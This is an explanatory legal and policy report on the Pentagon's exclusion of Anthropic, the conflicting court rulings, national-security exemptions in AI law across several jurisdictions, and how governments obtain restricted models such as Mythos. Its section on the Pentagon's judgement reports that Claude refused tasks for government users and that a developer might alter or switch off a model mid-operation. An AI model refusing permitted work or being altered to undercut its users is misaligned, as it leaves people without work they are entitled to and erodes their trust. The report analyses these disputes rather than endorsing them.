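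She relied partly on a decision that the D.C. Circuit had issued nine days earlier. The court held that the Pentagon should have given Hesai, a Chinese sensor maker, notice and a chance to reply before labelling it a "Chinese military company". The day after that decision, Anthropic's lawyers sent the D.C. Circuit a letter enclosing a new ruling, presumably this one, but their claim still failed. A Chinese company therefore seems to have won a right to advance notice that an American one was denied, though the exception for urgent cases in section 4713 may explain the difference.

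That exception is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's conduct. Anthropic pointed out that the Pentagon expected it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months while forbidding other contractors to use the model. A department might reasonably need time to replace software it depends on, but if the Pentagon could safely run Claude until the autumn, it could probably have waited two weeks in March to read Anthropic's answer.

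### Claude's refusals and the Pentagon's judgement

Both courts assessed largely the same memo by Michael but judged the risk very differently. In the D.C. Circuit's opinion, Katsas found "ample support" for the exclusion. He noted that Anthropic admits to building restrictions into Claude, and that these had stopped it from performing tasks for government users "on more than one occasion". He also cited the dispute over an overseas military operation, which he said had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed.

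Lin gave the same kind of evidence much less weight and regarded the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention as a problem that Anthropic had already fixed. The record does not show whether the Anthropic executive who asked Palantir about the Maduro raid was concerned with Claude's abilities, the law or morality. Before the designation, Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic had no objection to Claude's use in the raid.

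Katsas is right that a refusal can matter even when nobody intends harm. A model keeps its developer's training when it runs on a classified network, and no contract term can guarantee that it will obey every lawful order. His opinion describes how Anthropic trains Claude on a written constitution of general principles, such as weighing helpfulness against harm. Users may struggle to predict what a model trained that way will refuse.

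But the government conceded in California that Claude is no riskier than any other "black box" model. Other developers also train their models to refuse some requests, so this reasoning would apply to the Pentagon's remaining suppliers too. The two sides had disagreed over two written limits that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing, not over trained refusals. If Amodei had signed on 27 February, the same model would have stayed on the same computers and refused the same requests, presumably without any designation. Unpredictable refusals are a good reason to test every developer's models thoroughly.

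The remaining issue is trust, which the government's lawyers treated as the main one. At the hearing in May, Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. A customer that cannot inspect what it is buying has to rely more on its trust in the seller, and a court is badly placed to judge how much a defence secretary should trust a supplier. This is probably the best argument for the majority's result.

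The judges also disagreed about how closely to examine such a claim. Katsas thought courts owe the Pentagon "more deference" on questions that involve assessing national security. Lin accepted that she owed deference but still wanted a reason to suspect Anthropic of planning sabotage, and found none. She noticed that the government's explanation kept changing. On 17 March Michael declared it reasonably likely that Anthropic would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from model updates.

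She also checked whether the Pentagon had followed the required procedures. A regulation requires the under secretary for intelligence to assess the risk before a designation under section 3252. Michael made the assessment instead, while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic. The statute requires the Pentagon to tell Congress which milder measures it considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent six identical letters to congressional committees, and none discussed milder measures. These steps matter more under section 3252 than they might elsewhere because they replace a hearing for the supplier.

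### What the government may still do

Lin left the Pentagon free to buy AI from any supplier and to end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means. Her earlier injunction had said expressly that it did not require the Pentagon to use Claude. She rejected Anthropic's separate claim that the president had no constitutional power to order agencies to stop using its products, because she found the company's argument too thin. A similar order might therefore stand if a president gave it without the hostility and let the company respond first.

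The D.C. Circuit's ruling allows the Pentagon to keep Claude out of its information systems and to stop contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work. It does not revive the president's government-wide ban or Hegseth's order that contractors end all commercial dealings with the company. The government conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order.

Hegseth might not need that order to enforce the boycott. Lin observed that the Pentagon has broad authority to choose its contractors and could quietly decline to sign new contracts with companies that ignored the boycott. A contractor that lost a bid would rarely learn whether its use of Claude was the reason.

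The Justice Department told the California court that the designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude for commercial work or for other federal agencies, according to the law firm Wiley's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. It also said a contractor could use Claude under a general licence to write software for a Pentagon national security system, unless the Pentagon forbade it by some other means. But these statements concerned the designation under section 3252, which Lin has now struck down. A contractor cannot safely assume that they also apply to the exclusion under section 4713, which is still in force.

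### The petition for rehearing and the California appeal

On 13 October Anthropic asked the same three D.C. Circuit judges, or the full court, to reconsider the ruling. In its petition, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues that the ruling gives "the Secretary (and others)" almost unlimited power over contractors. The "others" matter because any agency head can use section 4713. A health or housing department that disliked a supplier's usage policy could try the same thing if it could make a national security case.

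Anthropic also argues that Hegseth skipped the notice Congress required, and that the ruling conflicts with Lin's and with earlier Supreme Court and D.C. Circuit decisions. The petition was still pending in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take the case because it has overturned panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are a small sample and full-court rehearings are rare, but a dissent on the meaning of the statute and Lin's contrary ruling on much the same facts probably improve Anthropic's chances.

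In California, the government appealed Lin's March injunction but did not ask for an emergency stay. The parties then agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Lin's August decision has since superseded that injunction, so the government would have to appeal the later decision to undo her findings. It normally has 60 days from the final judgment to do that, and it is unclear whether it has appealed.

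### What other suppliers are likely to conclude

Companies reacted to the February orders before any court had ruled on them. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic, many apparently afraid of being associated with it. One partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which has nothing to do with weapons. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and reduce its 2026 revenue by several billion dollars. The government offered no evidence against Anthropic's figures.

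The government pointed out that Anthropic's revenue and valuation kept rising in the following months. Lin thought this proved little, because her injunction was by then protecting the company. But the growth suggests that the exclusion under section 4713, which stayed in force throughout, hurt Anthropic less than the measures she had blocked. A large developer with many private customers can probably survive losing the Pentagon's business, as long as the Pentagon can't drive those customers away too. A small company that sells mainly to defence contractors doesn't have other customers to fall back on.

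The September ruling may still drive away customers it does not bind. In Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*, lawyers at the firm Blank Rome advise contractors to assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely, though neither court has required that. A contractor that can switch models in a few weeks has little reason to risk a Pentagon contract over the difference between Claude and a rival, or to pay lawyers to find out exactly what the exclusion covers.

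CCIA argues that the ruling turns a defence against foreign espionage into a potentially coercive procurement tool. The association supported Anthropic in court and represents companies that sell to the government, so its concern is unsurprising. But it is right on its main legal point, that a supplier can no longer assume that being open about its limits and having no tie to a foreign power will keep it outside the statute.

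The ruling also gives suppliers a reason not to enforce their limits through technical controls. Anthropic's two limits were only written terms, whereas OpenAI's classifiers can block a Pentagon user's request, which is much closer to controlling a product so as to decline a use. The Pentagon agreed to OpenAI's arrangement and has shown no sign of wanting to designate the company. If the two came into conflict, however, OpenAI's stronger safeguards would give the government a better case under section 4713 than it had against Anthropic. A cautious supplier might therefore write its limits into the contract and leave out any means of enforcing them.

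A supplier might also raise its objections sooner. Anthropic refused after the military had built Claude into its classified systems, which made the refusal look like a threat to current operations. If a developer rejects the same terms before its first contract, the Pentagon has no software to remove and much less reason to call the developer a danger.

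## Which laws exempt military and intelligence use

No American statute on AI covered the two uses that Anthropic and the Pentagon disagreed about, so the company tried to limit them by contract. The European Union has a statute on AI, but it exempts the armed forces. Elsewhere, the exemption often comes from a little-read definition, such as that of a "national security system".

### What "exclusively" does in the EU AI Act

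Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act contains two exclusions. The first preserves the division of powers between the EU and its member states, so the act does not apply to areas outside EU law or affect member states' powers over national security. The second depends on purpose. The act does not apply to an AI system "where and in so far" as someone sells or uses it "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". This exclusion covers private contractors doing such work as well as ministries.

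The word "exclusively" means that a company is not exempt from the act merely because an army is among its customers. Recital 24, in the act's preamble, explains how to treat mixed cases.

| Situation | Does the act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells a targeting system only to armies | No |
| A company sells one image-analysis system to armies and to police forces | Yes, and the company must make it comply, but an army's own military use stays outside |
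| An army buys an ordinary commercial system and plans operations with it | Not to that use |
| An army lends its drone software to a civilian agency searching for flood victims | Yes, even if the loan is temporary, and the agency must make sure the software complies |

Some domestic intelligence services, such as France's DGSI, also investigate terrorist offences for prosecutors. If the DGSI runs live face recognition on street cameras to catch a suspect, the EU AI Act treats this as law enforcement and allows it only in listed cases, normally with prior approval from a judge or an independent authority. The act does not apply if the DGSI runs the same search to protect national security. The act does not define national security, and the DGSI would be the first to decide which kind of search it was conducting.

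The EU AI Act's exclusion for military and national security uses refers to AI "systems" and does not mention general-purpose "models", which have their own chapter in the act. Developers of these models must document them, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. For the most capable models, they must also assess and reduce serious risks, protect the weights and report serious incidents. These duties apply because the developer puts the model on the EU market, and they still apply if it also sells the model to a defence ministry. The regulator can therefore question the developer about the model, but it cannot ask the ministry how the ministry uses it.

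It is less clear whether the act covers a version of a model built only for a ministry, as Claude Gov is for American agencies. Read literally, the exclusion does not help the developer, because it covers systems, not models. But it would be odd for the act to exempt a weapon and regulate the model inside it, and the developer could also rely on the sentence about national security powers. The developer would probably be exempt for changes made solely for the ministry, but not for the base model if it sells that to everyone else.

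### The EU court's data retention rulings

Britain, France and Belgium each had laws that made phone and internet companies keep their customers' traffic and location data, or hand it over, in bulk. The governments argued that EU privacy law did not apply because these laws protected national security, which the EU treaties leave to each member state. On 6 October 2020, in *Privacy International* and *La Quadrature du Net*, the EU Court of Justice held that a state cannot set EU law aside merely by acting for national security. EU law applied because the national laws imposed duties on companies whose handling of personal data it already regulated.

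The court ruled out the indiscriminate handover of data to British intelligence agencies. It allowed a state to order general data retention only while it faces a real and serious threat to national security that is present or foreseeable. The order must be limited in time, and a court or independent body must be able to review it. In April 2021 the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court, relied on this exception to let general retention continue because of the terrorist threat, but told the government to reassess the threat regularly.

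The 2020 rulings do not cover what an intelligence agency does without placing a duty on a company. EU privacy law would probably apply if a member state ordered AI developers to store every user's conversations for its intelligence agency, but probably not if the agency ran an open-weight model on its own servers. The rulings are also less useful against the AI Act's exclusion, because legislators, writing after 2020, extended it to military and security work "regardless of the type of entity" that does it. A court could still decide that a use was not exclusively for national security.

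### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, Britain, Israel and the United States signed it, but the United States has not ratified it and so is not bound by it.

The convention does not cover national defence at all. For national security, a state "shall not be required" to apply the convention, on the understanding that its activities comply with international law, including human rights law, and respect its democratic institutions. That condition creates few new duties, since states already had to obey the human rights treaties they had joined, but it makes it harder for a government to present the exemption as permission to act unlawfully.

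### National security systems in the United States

The current American civilian rules on AI exempt an AI system if it is part of a national security system, as Mondaq's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy* notes. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets management rules for federal agencies, issued these rules in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21. They require minimum safeguards for "high-impact" AI, meaning AI whose output could significantly affect people's rights or safety, and an agency must stop using such a system if it cannot reduce the risks properly.

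By statute, a national security system is one whose use involves intelligence, code-breaking, or the command of forces or weapons, or that is critical to a military or intelligence mission. Systems that handle classified information also count, but routine applications such as payroll generally do not. The Pentagon could therefore use the same model for payroll and for targeting, and the civilian rules would cover only the payroll use.

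Civilian agencies can also waive individual safeguards. An agency's chief AI officer may do so for a particular system after finding in writing that the safeguard would increase overall risk or seriously obstruct critical work. The agency must then track the waiver, report it to OMB and disclose it publicly, according to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*.

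When OMB issued the first version of the civilian rules, it said that the executive order it was acting under barred it from covering national security systems, and it promised a separate memorandum for those systems (OMB, 2024).

### What the 2024 framework prohibited

President Biden signed that memorandum in October 2024. The White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024), published with it, placed every federal use of AI under either the civilian rules or the framework's own rules.

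It banned nine uses of AI. Agencies could not, for example, use AI to track people solely because they had exercised their constitutional rights, to infer someone's religion or sexual orientation from biometric data alone, or to make the final decision on an asylum claim. They also could not remove humans from the steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. They could use AI to estimate civilian casualties before a strike only after rigorous testing and with oversight by trained staff.

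Some of the bans added little to existing law, such as the one on "unlawfully" suppressing free speech. All nine applied only when an agency acted with the forbidden "intent or purpose", a qualifier much like "intentionally" in OpenAI's contract. Neither of Anthropic's two limits was on the list. An agency could have mapped the movements of a whole city, for reasons unrelated to anyone's opinions, without clearly breaking a ban. The framework left autonomous weapons to the Pentagon's directive.

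For permitted but risky uses, such as labelling someone a suspected terrorist, agencies had to assess the risks in writing and test the system in realistic conditions. Where feasible, they also needed an evaluation from reviewers who had not helped develop it. They had to reject the system if its benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks. Agencies could waive these procedures but apparently not the nine bans, because the waiver rules were in the part of the framework on procedures.

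### What replaced it

Memorandum 11 also rescinded the 2024 memorandum's "associated guidance", and therefore the framework. The White House ordered three replacements within 90 days, by 3 September. One was a policy on AI in national security systems, from OMB and the committee that sets security rules for such systems. The others were a classified annex and a revised directive on autonomous weapons.

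No public announcement of any of the three is known. The annex may well exist, since nobody has to announce a classified document. The lack of an announcement about the policy is more troubling, because the policy is supposed to contain the reporting requirements. The old rules ended the day the president signed, and national security agencies may have had no general rules on AI since then beyond Memorandum 11 and whatever rules each agency kept of its own.

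Memorandum 11 says the new policy should follow the civilian rules as closely as is "appropriate", which could restore risk assessments, testing and perhaps reports on waivers. The policy would probably not restore the bans, because the civilian rules consist mostly of procedures.

Horowitz, who helped write the Biden-era policies, sees "more continuity than change" between the two memoranda (Nguyen and Horowitz). He is partly right, because both memoranda call for faster adoption, testing before use and commanders who answer for the results, and the 2024 memorandum also had a classified annex. But the 2024 framework published its bans, so anyone could check them against any agency conduct that came to light. Memorandum 11's public text has only general principles in their place. EPIC adds that these principles refer to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although the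 Constitution also protects non-citizens in the United States.

### The autonomous weapons directive

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, in 2012 and last revised it in January 2023. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. Most such weapons must pass a review by senior officials before development and again before the military fields them, but the directive does not ban them. One of the three officials who must approve development is the under secretary for research and engineering, the post Emil Michael now holds.

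Several kinds of weapon are exempt from this review. One is a system that defends a base or ship against sudden or massed attacks under an operator's supervision, a situation similar to the drone attack that Michael put to Anthropic. Another is a semi-autonomous weapon, which attacks only targets that an operator has selected. A frontier model that proposes targets for an officer to approve might therefore never reach the senior reviewers, even if the officer approves nearly everything. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use any frontier model inside an autonomous weapon.

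Outsiders have rarely been able to observe the senior review. In March 2019, more than six years after the directive appeared, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet needed one, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). This could mean that nobody had proposed a weapon that required the review, or that officials had categorized their projects so as to avoid it.

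The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the review for urgent military need. Section 1061 of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the Pentagon to notify the congressional defence committees of each waiver within 30 days, identifying the weapon, the reasons for the waiver and its expected duration. The requirement also covers any "successor directive", but if a new directive exempted more weapons from the review, the Pentagon would need fewer waivers and Congress would receive fewer notices.

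Officials had announced an update before Memorandum 11 ordered one, and even some former officials who value the directive think it needs revising. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the directive's definitions without replacing them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would treat the whole chain of software from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system, which could bring models that propose targets under review. It also notes that the directive will now have a fixed annual revision for the first time. Annual revision is sensible for a technology that changes this fast, but it also gives each Pentagon head a yearly opportunity to loosen the rules.

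Jack Shanahan, the former head of the Pentagon's AI centre, told Breaking Defense that the 90-day deadline for the rewrite was tight. A week after the memorandum, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to Hegseth that a hasty revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. He added that an adversary might trick a poorly tested weapon into killing civilians in an allied country so that the ally would close its bases to American forces. He asked for answers by 26 June.

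The Pentagon seems to have missed the deadline. On 23 September, Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, still described the existing senior review as current policy. They write that the Pentagon wants a faster review because a model may need retraining on fresh battlefield data, and testing one version can take longer than building the next. But skipping the tests is also dangerous, because small changes in training can alter a model's behaviour in hard-to-see ways. They suggest placing legal and military advisers inside the companies so that review could run alongside development.

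### Why state laws stop at the developer

California's SB 53 places its duties on companies that train frontier models, so an agency that only uses one has no duties under it. The state could do little more to bind federal agencies, because the Supreme Court has held since *McCulloch v. Maryland* (1819) that states may not control the federal government's operations unless Congress consents.

California's legislators also gave the federal government exemptions that the Constitution did not clearly require. The act's definition of catastrophic risk excludes "lawful activity of the federal government", so a developer need not consider what the Pentagon might lawfully do with its model. The act does not apply where it "strictly conflicts" with a federal agency's contract with a developer. A Pentagon contract that forbade a developer to disclose certain incidents might therefore override the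 duty to report them to California. Otherwise, the developer's duties continue even if the Pentagon is its largest customer. New York's RAISE Act also regulates developers but not federal users.

### Britain and China

Britain has no general AI statute that could exempt military or intelligence use. Its intelligence agencies work under surveillance law, which in one respect covers more than American law. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an agency generally needs a warrant to keep a "bulk personal dataset", a collection of records mostly about people of no interest to it, even if it bought the data. A minister issues the warrant, and an independent judicial commissioner must approve it. Parliament created a lighter procedure in 2024 for data in which people have little or no expectation of privacy, but the act still regulates the kind of purchase that Amodei worried about. Safeguards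 on military AI are weaker because they are mainly the Ministry of Defence's own policies, which ministers can change.

China's main rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. They do not cover an army or intelligence service that uses a model internally, so they need no military exemption. The Data Security Law leaves military data to separate rules made by the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. The National Intelligence Law requires organisations and citizens to support and cooperate with intelligence work, so a Chinese developer that refused such work on Anthropic's grounds could be breaking the law.

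### International statements on military AI

Governments have partly filled the gap with political statements, which no court can enforce. The United States launched a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 countries have endorsed it. It calls for legal reviews, testing and the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The 2024 framework instructed American agencies that their military use of AI "shall adhere" to the declaration, but that instruction ended when the president rescinded the framework.

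A separate series of summits on responsible military AI has lost support. About 60 countries, including the United States but not China, endorsed a "blueprint for action" in Seoul in 2024. At the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, 35 of 85 countries signed the declaration, and the United States and China declined.

Governments are discussing a binding agreement on autonomous weapons in Geneva under a UN weapons convention. Decisions there require consensus, so a single state can block a treaty. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reports that a growing number of states want regulation or a ban. Governments met there in early March, days after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic. Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) described that break as a sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards.

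### Are the exemptions justified?

Secrecy is the most obvious reason for an exemption. If an army had to register every AI system in a public database, as some civilian users of high-risk systems must under the EU AI Act, an enemy could read the list. But a government can still apply strict rules to a system it keeps secret. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* sets cybersecurity requirements for national security systems that are at least as strict as those for civilian systems. Secrecy is a good reason to have cleared inspectors review test results instead of the public, but it doesn't justify skipping the tests.

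The European exemptions also reflect limits on the powers of the EU and the Council of Europe. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes national defence from its work. These limits give national parliaments no reason to adopt the same exemptions, and in the United States the Constitution expressly lets Congress make rules for the armed forces.

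Another argument for exemptions is that soldiers and spies already have their own lawyers, inspectors and testers. Where those people have real power, as Britain's judicial commissioners do, a second regulator might add little. But separate oversight can justify an exemption only if it is staffed. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's office for responsible AI use had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, according to the Government Accountability Office, which audits for Congress. The auditors also found that 29 of the 64 tasks in the Pentagon's responsible AI plan were unfinished in April, and that its working council on the subject had not met from late 2024 until August 2025.

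### The law that still applies

An agency exempt from an AI statute must still obey other laws. The US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches whether an analyst or a model conducts them. The law of armed conflict requires forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, take feasible precautions and refrain from attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm. Wood and Hamilton note that the United States has reviewed new weapons for compliance with the law of war since 1974. That review is separate from the senior review of autonomous weapons.

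Laws that are not specific to AI can constrain even secret programmes. In *Big Brother Watch v. United Kingdom* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights found that Britain's former system for intercepting communications in bulk violated the rights to privacy and free expression. The court accepted bulk interception in principle but required safeguards at every stage, including independent authorisation at the start. Although the EU AI Act would not apply, an intelligence service in a Council of Europe country that used a frontier model to search such data would have to meet the same standard. The case began after Edward Snowden's disclosures in 2013 and took eight years.

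An exemption mainly frees an agency from the duty to test, document and report before anything goes wrong. Suppose a model wrongly identifies a school as a barracks and an officer approves the strike. The law of war requires the officer to have taken feasible precautions, and whether the officer did so depends partly on how reliable they had reason to think the model was. If no rule required someone to measure the model's error rate and pass on the result, investigators might struggle to determine this.

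## How states obtain restricted models

Even a military that no AI statute covers needs a supplier for its models. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, its best model, but withheld it from the public because it considered the model's hacking capabilities too dangerous for wide release. The Pentagon had designated the company a supply chain risk five weeks earlier. Less than two weeks after the announcement, news reports said that the NSA, a Defense Department agency, was using Mythos despite these apparent obstacles.

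### Who had Mythos

Anthropic announced the first version, Mythos Preview, on 7 April. It gave the model to partners in a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic named eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and said that more than 40 other organisations had access. None of the named partners was a government body.

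Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on 19 April that the NSA was among the unnamed organisations. Two sources said the agency was using Mythos, and one said its use was spreading within the Pentagon. Nobody explained what the NSA used it for, though other organisations mostly scanned their own systems for weaknesses. Reuters said in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the story. The strongest evidence comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which listed as an undisputed fact that Anthropic had extended access to "government partners". The court did not name them, but it cited news reports that the NSA and NASA had begun deploying the model.

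Civilian agencies were also interested. On 14 April Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer, told Cabinet departments that the White House budget office was setting up protections so that they could begin using Mythos. His email, which Bloomberg obtained and the Miami Herald reported, did not promise access or give a date. An official then played down the plan in Nextgov's *OMB’s examination of Mythos is ‘not giving access to anything to agencies’* (2026). Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, had announced on 2 March that his department was ending all use of Anthropic's products, but on 17 April he and the White House chief of staff met Amodei to discuss using Mythos in government.

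Politico reported that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation was testing the model's hacking skills, and described this as sidestepping the president's ban. Reuters could not confirm the testing (*Federal agencies skirt Trump's Anthropic ban to test its advanced AI model*, 2026). If it happened, it was probably lawful, because Judge Lin had suspended the ban on 26 March. The NSA's position was more awkward because the Pentagon's separate exclusion of Anthropic was still in force. The Pentagon was removing the company's products while the NSA, one of its agencies, installed a new one.

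### Europe's three-month wait

The European Commission began asking for access in the spring. OpenAI gave it access to a new model. Anthropic declined a meeting with members of the European Parliament and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* quotes Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier as saying the Commission would secure access "if needed" once its enforcement powers began in August.

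On 1 June, Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026) reported that ENISA would join Project Glasswing. The Commission confirmed only "productive meetings", according to Reuters' *EU has had productive meetings with Anthropic over possible future access* (2026). Anthropic had made an offer in June, but a source told Agence Europe, in *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*, that the two sides still had to agree on terms for secure access.

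The next day Anthropic announced about 150 more partners in over 15 countries. They included NATO, according to a Financial Times report cited by 9to5Mac. ENISA was still waiting for access. Regnier confirmed on 10 September that the agency had Mythos 5 and was testing it (AFP, *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access*, 2026). By then Anthropic had a newer version, 5.1, which ENISA still had no access to (Nieuws.nl, *EU-cyberwaakhond test Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI*, 2026).

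The American export directive of 12 June explains little of this delay, since the government lifted it after 18 days. The talks over secure access probably took longer. The Commission's new powers may have helped it in those talks, but there is no public sign that it used them, and Regnier credited "constructive engagement".

### Access through testing

Britain got Mythos about five months before ENISA did. According to Axios, British counterparts of the NSA said they had access through the country's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models. A developer that shares a model with a government's testers may therefore also be sharing it with that government's intelligence agencies, unless the terms bar the testers from passing on access.

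A developer that runs a model on its own servers and gives testers access to it can end that access, and can notice if the testers start attacking real networks. It loses most of that control once it hands over a copy of the model.

### Versions made for governments

A government may also get a model with fewer restrictions than the public version. Federal agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in March 2025 national security users got Claude Gov, which has a looser usage policy. That August, Anthropic agreed with the General Services Administration to offer Claude Gov to all three branches of government, which made a model built for national security work available to courts and congressional offices.

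Mythos 5, which lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards, follows the same pattern. But the developer chooses which restrictions to loosen, and Anthropic would not loosen its last two restrictions for the Pentagon. A government version could also be stricter than the one private partners get. Barbaccia's April email mentioned safeguards for "potentially releasing a modified version of the model" to agencies.

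### What the Defense Production Act allows

In February, Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act against Anthropic. The act dates from the Korean War and lets the president direct private industry for national defence. In *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, Rozenshtein (2026) explains that Title I of the act, the part Hegseth probably meant, contains two kinds of power.

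One power lets the government place priority orders, which a company must fill before its other orders. Agencies use this power routinely, including for software. If Anthropic were short of computing capacity, such an order could put the Pentagon's requests ahead of a bank's.

The other goes much further, letting the president require a company to accept a contract and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions he considers necessary for national defence. The government rationed aluminium and copper this way during the Korean War, and redirected medical supplies during the coronavirus pandemic. Courts have rarely had to decide how far the power extends.

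How the Defense Production Act applies to an AI model depends on what the government demands. Suppose the Pentagon wanted the existing Claude without the usage policy. Its lawyers would argue that this was the same product on different terms. Anthropic would answer that the limits are part of the service and that it doesn't sell Claude to anyone without them. A regulation lets companies refuse priority orders for things they do not supply, or from buyers who reject their regular terms, unless the Commerce Department directs otherwise. Rozenshtein thinks neither side is certain to win, but that the act's broad wording on allocation arguably favours the government.

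The government would have a weaker case if it ordered Anthropic to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain requests. A retrained model looks like a new product, and the act does not clearly authorize the president to make a company invent one. The government's best textual argument is that the act's definition of "services" includes developing critical technology, but courts are suspicious when officials claim vast powers from ambiguous statutes. In a 2016 case, a judge refused to make Apple help the FBI get into a locked iPhone, though the government relied on a much vaguer law in that case. Anthropic could also raise the free speech objection that its supporters made in court, which courts have not settled.

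The Pentagon might not have needed the retraining. Anthropic's two limits existed only in the usage policy, so an order removing that policy would have given the Pentagon most of what it wanted, and the order would have rested on the stronger of the two legal arguments. The government could argue similarly that Mythos is an existing product, because Anthropic already supplies it to selected partners. That argument would be harder to make for a model that its developer had never supplied to anyone.

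An expert quoted in Air Force Times' *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum* said either demand would be "without precedent" in the act's history. According to Lawfare, the administration had apparently dropped the threat by 27 February and chosen the supply chain designation instead. The threat may still have been useful, because defying an order under the act is a crime. A company would probably comply under protest and ask a court for quick relief, and some boards would settle before then.

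The power to compel is also temporary. It was due to expire on 30 September, but a stopgap funding bill extended it to 11 December (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division B—Authorizing Extensions*, 2026). The president signed the bill in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. Congress could use the next renewal to specify whether the act covers the terms on which a developer supplies a model.

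### Use after the ban

Civilian agencies quickly obeyed the president's ban of 27 February. The federal personnel office blocked Claude immediately, the Department of Homeland Security prepared firewall blocks, and Treasury staff had lost access to Anthropic's models by the end of the following week. The Pentagon, which had called the company a danger, kept Claude much longer. Its deadline for removing the model was the start of September.

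Agencies that could do without Claude gave it up at once, but the military, which used it for targeting, reportedly kept using it against Iran, as Tillipman notes. This is a sensible way to replace software in wartime, but it means that a ban has the least effect where the government depends most on the product.

A phase-out lets the government keep using only the models it already has, and Anthropic did not have to supply each new one. But a copy of Claude already on the Pentagon's computers keeps working, so officials who wanted to use it after the deadline would face a legal obstacle but no technical one. Memorandum 11 also lets agencies grant waivers for suppliers they would otherwise have to drop.

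### Through another company's product

+972 Magazine reported in *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* (2025) that Israel's signals intelligence service, Unit 8200, asked OpenAI for direct access to its model after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. OpenAI refused, but the Israeli army later got its models through Microsoft's cloud service, according to the magazine. OpenAI told the Associated Press that it had no partnership with the Israeli military. Both accounts can be true, because Microsoft's customers don't need an agreement with OpenAI to use its models.

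An integrator such as Microsoft or Palantir can pass on only the models the developer gives it. A developer that wants to keep a restricted model from an army can leave the model out of the integrator's catalogue or require the integrator to name its customers. These measures work best before the integrator has built the model into a product the army relies on.

### Open weights and home-made models

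A government can download and use an open-weight model without anyone's cooperation. In 2024 Reuters reported that Chinese researchers, some of them from the People's Liberation Army's main research academy, had adapted an early version of Meta's Llama for military intelligence work. Meta's licence prohibited military use, but the company had no practical way to enforce it. Meta called the version outdated, and open weights at the time did leave the army with a model well behind the best, though one that Meta could not withdraw. To run a larger model at scale, the army would also need enough chips and engineers of its own.

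A state can also train a model itself. Unit 8200 did so after OpenAI's refusal, using a large store of intercepted Arabic conversations, according to +972 Magazine. It recruited help from reservists who worked for American technology companies. The model was still in training in late 2024, and it is unclear whether the unit ever used it. No supplier can set a usage policy for such a model or object to its use. But few governments have the computing power and expertise to build a rival to Mythos, which is far harder than building a specialised system for reading Arabic messages.

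### Export controls

A government with leading developers on its territory can decide which other governments use those developers' models. Once the US Commerce Department places a model under export control, the developer needs permission to supply it to foreigners, including allied governments' cybersecurity agencies. The department can approve some customers and refuse others.

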